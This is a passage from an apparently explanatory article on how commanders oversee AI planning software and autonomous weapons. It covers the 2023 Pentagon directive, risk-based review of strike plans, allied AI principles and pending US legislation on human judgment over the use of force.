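The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

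However, the situation can change after the commander sets the limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for what happened.

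The limits also cover only the situations someone anticipated, and a badly chosen weight in the objective would affect every plan at once. Some judgments, such as proportionality, can't be made fully in advance. Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with the military advantage of a particular attack, so it depends on who is near the target at the time. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that AI should assist with checks on rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity without replacing people.

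Break-even values could help here. If the planner had to return to the commander whenever a fact crossed its break-even value, a new weather report that put the drone's chance below 0.70 would reopen the decision, provided the report reached the planner.

### Saving full explanations for risky plans

Another option is to examine a few plans thoroughly and the rest briefly. Suppose 20 plans arrive in an hour, and staff classify two as high-risk because civilians are nearby or the plan uses up a scarce resource. Spending 20 minutes on each of those two and one minute on each of the other 18 would take 58 minutes.

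The Pentagon's directive sorts weapons in a similar way. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt, including weapons that strike only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

A flawed plan does not always look risky. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, software that sorts strikes by their danger to civilians will put that strike in the low-risk group, which gets the least attention. Suppose 3 of every 100 plans are flawed, and a full review catches 70 percent of flawed plans while a quick look catches 30 percent. If every plan got the full review, reviewers would catch 2.1 of the three on average. If sorting sent two of the three to the full review and one to a quick look, they would catch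 1.7. If it sent only one to the full review, they would catch 1.3.

Staff could measure this loss by fully reviewing a random sample of low-risk plans. That would be slow, because if 3 percent of those plans were flawed, reviewers would find only about two in a sample of 100. Disagreement between two planners with separate data, or a very small margin between the best two plans, may be a better reason for a full review than the planner's own risk estimate.

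The three arrangements can work together. Setting limits in advance makes the best use of a commander's time, and staff with their own sources are most likely to notice what the planner is missing. No published trial appears to compare them.

### What the rules require

The 2023 directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls.

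These requirements probably don't guarantee a commander an explanation of a plan. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a planner only recommends what weapons should do. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. The wording also requires relevant staff to be able to explain the technology, which an engineer could do without knowing why the software chose the drone in a particular case.

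The directive's term "appropriate" has no fixed meaning either. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is reasonable, but it means the directive cannot settle whether 86 seconds is enough.

The Defense Department's 2020 AI principles apply to its AI in general. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with methods and data sources that others can audit. This would help investigators find out afterwards that the drone's 0.9 came from trials in clear weather, but the principle does not require anyone to show the commander that fact beforehand.

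Allies use similar language. Under the "explainability and traceability" principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". A 2022 British defense policy comes closer to covering plans because it requires the relevant people to understand AI systems' outputs as well as the systems. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners and offers units draft procedures because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. None of these principles sets a minimum review time or lists what an explanation must contain.

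The US rules may change. In a 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command", the Miami Herald reported. That deadline has passed, but no new version appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

The House Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defense bill would have required the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that supports operational planning, develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The Senate committee's draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One argument for legislation, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), is that the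 executive branch can waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

A narrower bill comes closest to what the experiments support. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill, introduced by three House members in July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The convoy experiment suggested that a separate source helps people catch bad advice. But old records that the software has already used are also non-AI sources, and checking a target against them would only confirm any mistake they contain.
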